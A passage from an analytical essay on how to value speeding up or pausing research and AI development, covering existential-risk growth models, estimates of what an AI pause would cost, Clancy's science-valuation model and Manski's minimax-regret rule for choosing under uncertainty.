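Even a small effect on the risk of extinction could outweigh the 3.1% gain. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) puts the value of a year of life at about four times annual consumption. At that rate, 3.1% more consumption is worth about as much as lowering the probability of dying by 0.8 percentage points (3.1%/4). If 10% more researchers raised the probability of extinction by more than that, they would do more harm than good, even before counting future generations. If they lowered it by 0.8 points,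 the total benefit would be twice the growth model's estimate. I know of no method that could estimate their effect on extinction this precisely.

The same uncertainty applies to who ends up controlling strong AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind. At first the rival gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so anything that speeds up the leader's research also helps the rival. The 81% follows from assumptions about how quickly the rival could catch up, and nobody has measured it.

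Slowing down can backfire in Gan's model too. A government might cap the monthly risk its AI companies may take, or make them use older models for their research. Both rules lower the risk from the leader's own AI. But if the rival keeps racing, both raise the total risk to the world, because they slow the leader most towards the end of the race, when the rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

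### Faster growth and existential risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run, even if it is more dangerous at first. They start with *state risk*, the annual risk of an existential catastrophe that comes from having a given level of technology. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.) Cumulative risk is the annual risk at each level of technology multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels. The probability of survival is

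e^(−cumulative risk).

Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage that lasts 100 years and carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through is about 90%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 95%. If progress stops halfway, the risk continues every year and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. A catastrophe is also certain at any speed if later technology never becomes safe enough. In this simple model, speeding up all progress can lower cumulative risk or leave the outcome unchanged, but can't make it worse.

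Later technology might be safer because people will be richer. As income rises, extra consumption matters less compared with staying alive, so a sensible government gives up more of it for safety. The annual risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In their model, long-run survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

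In the numerical example, the annual risk is 0.1% today, technology grows by 2% a year and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would skip ten years of risk and raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. With the same numbers, a 3.1% head start in technology would skip about a year and a half of risk and raise the chance by 0.1 percentage points.

This reassuring result requires safety to speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule:

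annual risk = A ÷ (1 + t)².

If A grows like (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A instead grows like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Strong AI could create such a mismatch if it sped up weapons design while legislatures and international negotiations kept moving at human speed.

The result also changes if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this *transition risk* and assume that the annual risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed then multiplies the annual risk by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to develop the same technology, so without any change in policy, total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). It falls by 29% if ζ is 0.5, stays the same if ζ is 1, and rises by 41% if ζ is 1.5.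 A good policy response makes faster progress more likely to lower total risk, but doesn't guarantee it.

The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". But according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), growth can be too fast as well as too slow if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Raising growth from 2% to 3% a year might therefore make humanity safer, while raising it from 3% to 30% might make humanity less safe.

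Finally, the argument is strongest if governments respond sensibly to risk. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objects that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a policy failure could reverse their result if it were severe and lasting enough. Competition over strong AI might well be such a failure. Their model is therefore a reason to doubt that slower is always safer, but it doesn't show that a particular acceleration would be safe.

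### What delaying AI would cost

Published estimates of the cost of delay differ mainly because they assume different futures without the delay. For the simplest case, ordinary times, Clancy calculates in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* what it would be worth if US income per person grew by 2.1% instead of 2% for a single year. Everyone would be $90 a year richer, which comes to $765 billion for 340 million people over 25 years. Slightly longer lives would add $479 billion, for a total of about $1.2 trillion.

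Krier (2026), in a comment that the blog Marginal Revolution republished, cites this figure and argues that a pause in AI would have enormous cumulative costs. That is plausible, but the figure depends on the assumptions that growth returns to 2% and the gain lasts. If strong AI closed the gap after ten years, the income part would fall from $765 billion to $306 billion. To apply the estimate to a pause, we would also need to know how much growth AI adds.

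Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) makes an explicit assumption about how the two paths differ. It estimates that a two-year pause from 2028 would cost $112 trillion in lost AI revenue, in present value. It projects that AI revenue in 2040 would be $201 trillion without the pause, more than the whole world produces today, but only $26 trillion with it.

The two lost years explain only part of that difference. If the pause only delayed everything by two years, revenue in 2040 would be about $101 trillion, the figure for 2038 without a pause. Most of the remaining difference comes from the assumption that regulation after the pause halves the rate at which AI improves. In the same model, extending the pause from one year to four increases the immediate fall in the S&P 500 only from 27.5% to 29.6%. The estimate also assumes that economic growth would rise to 30% a year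 by 2040 without a pause. Bayesian Investor describes this as closer to what markets would predict in 2028 than to a genuine forecast.

Delaying AI development may lose much less value if computing power keeps growing in the meantime. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an AI company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then carries out the development it had postponed. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's wait it can develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and it uses the rest for more safety research. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

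Those figures depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If the research is more productive, customers lose only 4.1% under another version of the plan. The loss also depends on the period measured, because the plan under which customers lose 13% over five years gives them nothing for the first two. The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

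Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the cost in years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million in a year of delay. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below

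1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The acceptable risk therefore depends mainly on a guess about future medicine. When Bostrom allows for safety research during a delay, the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. These calculations count only people alive now. Bostrom notes that for someone who also counts future generations, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

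A delay can also give people time to find out whether a technology is dangerous. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish between learning by using a technology more widely, which may be impossible to undo, and learning by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of doing 1,000 worth of damage. Deploying it now is worth −10 on average. If waiting a year reduces the benefit to 95 but reveals whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 0.9 × 95, or 85.5, because people can abandon the technology if it is dangerous. If the year reveals nothing, it only postpones the benefits.

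## What can still be estimated, and on what assumptions

Funders and governments have to choose research policies now, whether or not anyone can predict their effects by 2100. Analysts therefore replace whatever they can't estimate with an assumption, and their methods differ mainly in what they assume.

### Counting only while the model holds

One method is to stop counting a policy's effects once the model may no longer apply. Suppose a policy brings a benefit b every year, and each year there is a chance h that the world changes so much that the model fails. The chance that the model still holds after t years is (1 − h)^t, so the policy is worth

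b + b(1 − h) + b(1 − h)² + … = b/h.

That is 50b if h is 2% and 10b if it is 10%.

Clancy applies this method to science, where the benefits take a long time to arrive. In the model, discoveries take 20 years to become technologies in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. The chance that the model still holds after 74 years is (1 − h)^74, so the same yearly benefit b, starting then, is worth (1 − h)^74 × b/h.

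| Yearly chance that the model fails (h) | Value if benefits start now | Value if they start after 74 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500b | 431b |
| 2% | 50b | 11b |
| 10% | 10b | 0.004b |

Raising h from 2% to 10% divides the value by five if the benefits start now, but by more than 2,500 if they start after 74 years.

Clancy's 2% rests on rough evidence. The largest part, for transformative AI, is based on estimates by a panel at the funder Open Philanthropy, whose members put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. The part for extinction comes from an estimate by Toby Ord. The 0.3% for a major economic break assumes one such break in about 300 years, that of the 1930s. A single break in that time is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to almost 2% a year.

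The panel gave its answers around 2023. Someone who now puts the chance of strong AI by 2043 at 75% would need to use an annual rate of almost 8% for AI alone. At 8%, the delayed benefit is worth only 0.03b.

### What science is worth in Clancy's model

If science stopped for a year, people 74 years later would have incomes 0.25% lower, and health would improve more slowly for a year. But a pause would also delay what Clancy calls the "time of perils", which begins around 2038 in the model, when small groups become able to engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. The question is whether the benefits of an extra year of science outweigh the harm expected from entering that period a year earlier.

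Clancy estimates the danger from the forecasting tournament on existential risk. Forecasts by superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions, imply that the time of perils would raise everyone's annual risk of death by 0.0021 percentage points, while those by biosecurity experts imply 0.0385 points. If extinction is impossible, science would do more harm than good only above about 0.13 points, so its benefits far exceed its harms on either forecast. A dollar spent on science would then do 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, using the superforecasters' figures, or 48 times as much using the experts'.

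These multiples are sensitive to the details of the model. In a simpler version, where a pause permanently lowers population growth, the 68 becomes 326. The forum post *Report on the desirability of science given new biotech* summarises an earlier version, in which Clancy's preferred figure was 220.

Allowing for extinction changes the conclusion more. In the version that gives 68, a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of the present welfare of everyone alive, or roughly 11 days. The superforecasters' answers imply that an extra year of peril carries a 0.00016% risk of extinction. Science is then worth the risk unless humanity's future after the model stops applying is worth more than

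0.03 ÷ 0.0000016 ≈ 19,000 years

of present welfare. On the experts' forecasts, the limit is only 95 years. The cut-off was meant to keep that distant future out of the calculation, but with extinction possible, the answer depends on it.

### Whether counting nothing is neutral

Ignoring a policy's effects after the model fails is roughly right if AI does so much research that any earlier lead disappears. It is wrong if the policy affects when strong AI arrives or whether anyone survives to use it. It also leaves out any improvement the policy makes to the world after strong AI arrives, which is the whole purpose of some research on controlling AI.

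The cut-off also gives early effects more weight than late ones. In the model, the danger starts after 15 years and the benefits after 74 years, so at 2% a year the first year of danger keeps 74% of its weight and the first year of benefits only 22%. Clancy calls 2% a conservative choice because it strengthens the case for pausing science, but someone arguing for a pause would have to use a lower rate to be conservative.

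The forum post's commenters object to using the same rate every year. One points out that a civilisation 10,000 years from now would then count for practically nothing. Another replies that we have almost no idea how to affect such a civilisation anyway.

Uncertainty about h is a better reason to let the rate fall over time. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.2% or 10%. The policy is then worth either 500b or 10b, for an average of 255b, whereas using the average rate of 5.1% gives about 20b. If the world still looks familiar in 2080, the low rate was probably the right one, and we should expect the model to last much longer.

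### Scenarios without probabilities

Analysts can also describe several futures without saying how likely each one is. Korinek (2023) recommends this in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, because leading AI experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single forecast. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a future in which AI progress takes off and misaligned systems pose severe risks. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, work out how different combinations of faster productivity growth, inequality and job losses would affect US federal debt. To evaluate a research policy this way, an analyst would simulate each future with and without the policy and report the difference for each future separately.

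Choosing the scenarios still requires judging how likely they are. Korinek's slides in JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024) list three, each of which Korinek considers more than 10% likely. That threshold is sensible for planning a budget, but it would exclude a 1% chance of hyperbolic growth, which can account for most of a policy's average effect.

Scenarios based on what AI can do may also leave most of the uncertainty in place. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and AI experts for forecasts. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, participants gave unconditional forecasts as well as forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. With rapid progress, they expected US growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025.

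Differences between the scenarios account for only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Learning which scenario was coming would therefore narrow the typical spread of the forecasts by less than 3%. Most of the disagreement is about how AI of a given capability would affect the economy. Scenarios that differed in how AI affects growth, for example in how long weak links last, would probably account for more of the disagreement.

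### Averages with judged probabilities

A funder who needs a single number can give each possibility a probability and take the average. Clancy does most of this for extinction risk, and thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. If the experts are right, Clancy sees an even chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, in which case slowing science wouldn't help. There is also an even chance that faster science would reduce the danger by finding defences sooner. That leaves

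0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

as the chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

Clancy stops there, citing a general aversion to extrapolating from models far beyond historical experience. This is wise, because the rest of the calculation depends on two effects that nobody has measured. If the 6% chance of harm is the only effect on extinction risk that we count, faster science is bad on average once the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. But the same judgements imply another 6% chance that faster science makes extinction less likely. If that benefit is as large as the harm, the two cancel, and faster science is good on average however valuable the future is.

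The 3 in 4 figure is also hard to check. Clancy trusts the superforecasters more partly because the participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risks. The participants most worried about AI also rated natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts, 14 times as likely as the least worried did, which suggests that some people are pessimistic in general. These are reasonable grounds for trusting one group over another, but they provide little evidence about viruses themselves.

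### Bounds that hold under every model

The economist Charles Manski prefers reporting a range to reporting a single number that isn't credible. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) restates his Law of Decreasing Credibility: stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. An analyst should therefore start with assumptions that most people accept, find every answer consistent with them and the data, and be open about adding any stronger assumptions.

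A mild assumption can limit the range of possible values for something that was never measured. Suppose a medical trial compares a full dose of a drug with no drug, and a doctor wants to know the effects of half a dose. If a higher dose never makes the drug less effective or its side effects rarer, the results for half a dose must lie between the two that the trial measured.

The same approach gives estimates a funder could use for the effect of 10% more researchers, as long as people keep doing the research. With technology growing by 1% a year, the three pairs of λ and β described earlier give a gap in technology of 0.7%, 0.9% and 1.0% after ten years, and between 2.4% and 3.1% in the long run.

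If strong AI might transform research, the possible long-run effect of today's choices on innovation ranges from almost zero upward, with no finite limit. Assuming that more research never makes technology worse keeps the lower end from falling below zero, but doesn't establish that people are better off. To narrow the range further, the analyst has to assume something about AI that the data can't confirm. Bounds don't remove the need for that assumption, but they show which assumption produces a precise answer.

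### Short horizons and single fields

Analysts can also ask narrower questions that near-term evidence can answer. AI Frontiers recommends tracking which assumptions about AI hold in current economic data instead of guessing about the distant future. One of the grants Clancy considers would fund a group that runs randomised trials inside the agencies that fund science. Such a trial could show within a few years whether a new way of choosing projects produces more useful results, and it would not require a forecast of growth in 2060.

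A few years of outcomes may not show whether forecasts are accurate. Clancy describes a study in which experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently one occurred. Clancy counts this as slight evidence that experts are too pessimistic, but if the expected number really were 2.75, there would still be about a 24% chance of one attack or none.

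Short studies can also measure the wrong outcome. Manski compares researchers who measure whatever is easiest to a drunk who looks for a lost key under a lamppost because that's where the light is. In Clancy's model, a ten-year study of a science policy would end 64 years before the first benefits reached the average person. Researchers could count papers, patents and successful drug trials, but they would again need a growth model to turn those counts into long-run income.

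### The case that the problem is overstated

An economist in 1900 who expected US income per person to keep growing at about 2% a year would have been roughly right for more than a century, without foreseeing antibiotics or computers. Growiec and Prettner note that if AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, its potential to accelerate growth may look limited. On this view, an estimate that ignores strong AI could also turn out roughly right.

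Nobody can avoid choosing what to fund. A government that spends a billion dollars on research instead of hospitals is acting as if it knew research was worth more. An explicit estimate, however rough, at least lets other people see and criticise the assumptions. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) presents a tool Clancy built to help funders make such estimates. The tool compares two paths over 300 years and converts the difference into an equivalent amount of cash today.

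A rough estimate may also be enough to make a decision. In 80,000 Hours' *Matt Clancy whether science is good*, Clancy imagines spending $1 billion a year to make science 10% more effective. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science, so this would be like adding $36 billion. If each dollar of science is worth $70 to society, the gain is about $2.5 trillion a year. The spending would break even if a dollar of science were worth just three cents, so it would still be worthwhile even if the $70 estimate were about 2,500 times too high.

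This is a good answer to the complaint that the range of estimates is too wide to be useful. A range of $1 to $1,000 would be too wide for setting an exact budget but adequate for approving this project. However, with a 74-year delay, the margin disappears if h rises from 2% to 10%. For benefits that arrive after 20 years, the same change divides the value by only about 27. The argument also assumes that faster science does more good than harm, and the 10% improvement is an invented figure.

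The optimistic case is weaker when several models fit the past equally well but disagree about a future with strong AI. Electricity and computers didn't add to the number of researchers, so we can't use their history to estimate what would happen if a technology did. We can't get the estimate from a funder's decision either, because choosing research over hospitals implies only that research is worth more, which could mean twice as much or a million times as much.

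Real technology can't become infinite, so the effect must be finite even if the model gives it no finite value. But estimating it requires knowing what stops the growth.

### Choosing without the estimate

Manski suggests choosing the option with the smallest *maximum regret*. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option available in that future. This rule needs no probabilities, and it often favours splitting the money.

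A foundation deciding how to spend its research budget could train new scientists, who will be most valuable if people keep doing the research, or build an automated laboratory, which will be most valuable if AI takes it over. It could also publish scientific data in a form that both people and AI can use. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that public funders treat data and automated laboratories as shared facilities, like telescopes, while protecting curiosity-driven work. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* says that many useful datasets aren't accessible for training AI.

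The values below are invented, and half the money buys half the benefit.

| Use of the budget | Value if people do most research | Value if AI does most research | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train scientists | 100 | 20 | 130 |
| Build the laboratory | 30 | 150 | 70 |
| 35% on training, 65% on the laboratory | 54.5 | 104.5 | 45.5 |
| Publish data | 80 | 110 | 40 |

If training and the laboratory were the only options, Manski's formula would give the laboratory 130/(130 + 70), or 65%, of the money, and regret would be 45.5 in both futures. Publishing data is not the best choice in either future, but it does fairly well in both, so its maximum regret is below 45.5.

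The foundation can do better if it can change course. Suppose it spends half the money on data now and holds back the other half for two years, losing 5% of that half's value. If it learns by then who will do most research, it can spend the rest on training or the laboratory, and maximum regret falls from 40 to 24. If it learns nothing and spends the rest on data too, maximum regret rises only to 43.

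Holding back the whole budget would look even better in this example, but real laboratories and datasets take years to build. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, warn that governments may miss the chance to act if they wait until the risks and benefits of AI are unmistakable. They propose that governments start building the capacity to test AI systems and gather information now, and put off most restrictions until it is clear which ones they need. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, recommends having well-vetted policies ready because nobody knows when there will be a chance to adopt them.

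Manski's rule still needs some estimates, because the values in the table are themselves innovation counterfactuals. If the laboratory were worth 1,500 instead of 150 in a world where AI does most research, the formula would give the laboratory 95% of the money when the alternative is training. The maximum regret of publishing data would rise to 1,390. The future we know least about can therefore dominate the result of this rule, just as it dominates an average.

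The foundation needs the least information when one option is better in every future. For example, IFP expects the approval process to delay new drugs for years even if AI speeds up discovery. If safely shortening that process is the better use of money when people discover the drugs, it is probably better by a wider margin when AI discovers many more. The foundation can then choose it without forecasting how many drugs AI will find.

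Some research decisions can't be reversed. A funder can close a laboratory or stop renewing a grant, but nobody can withdraw a published method for making a virus deadlier. Clancy recommends setting aside the risk of catastrophe when judging most ways to speed up science, but makes an exception for fields that could produce such methods.
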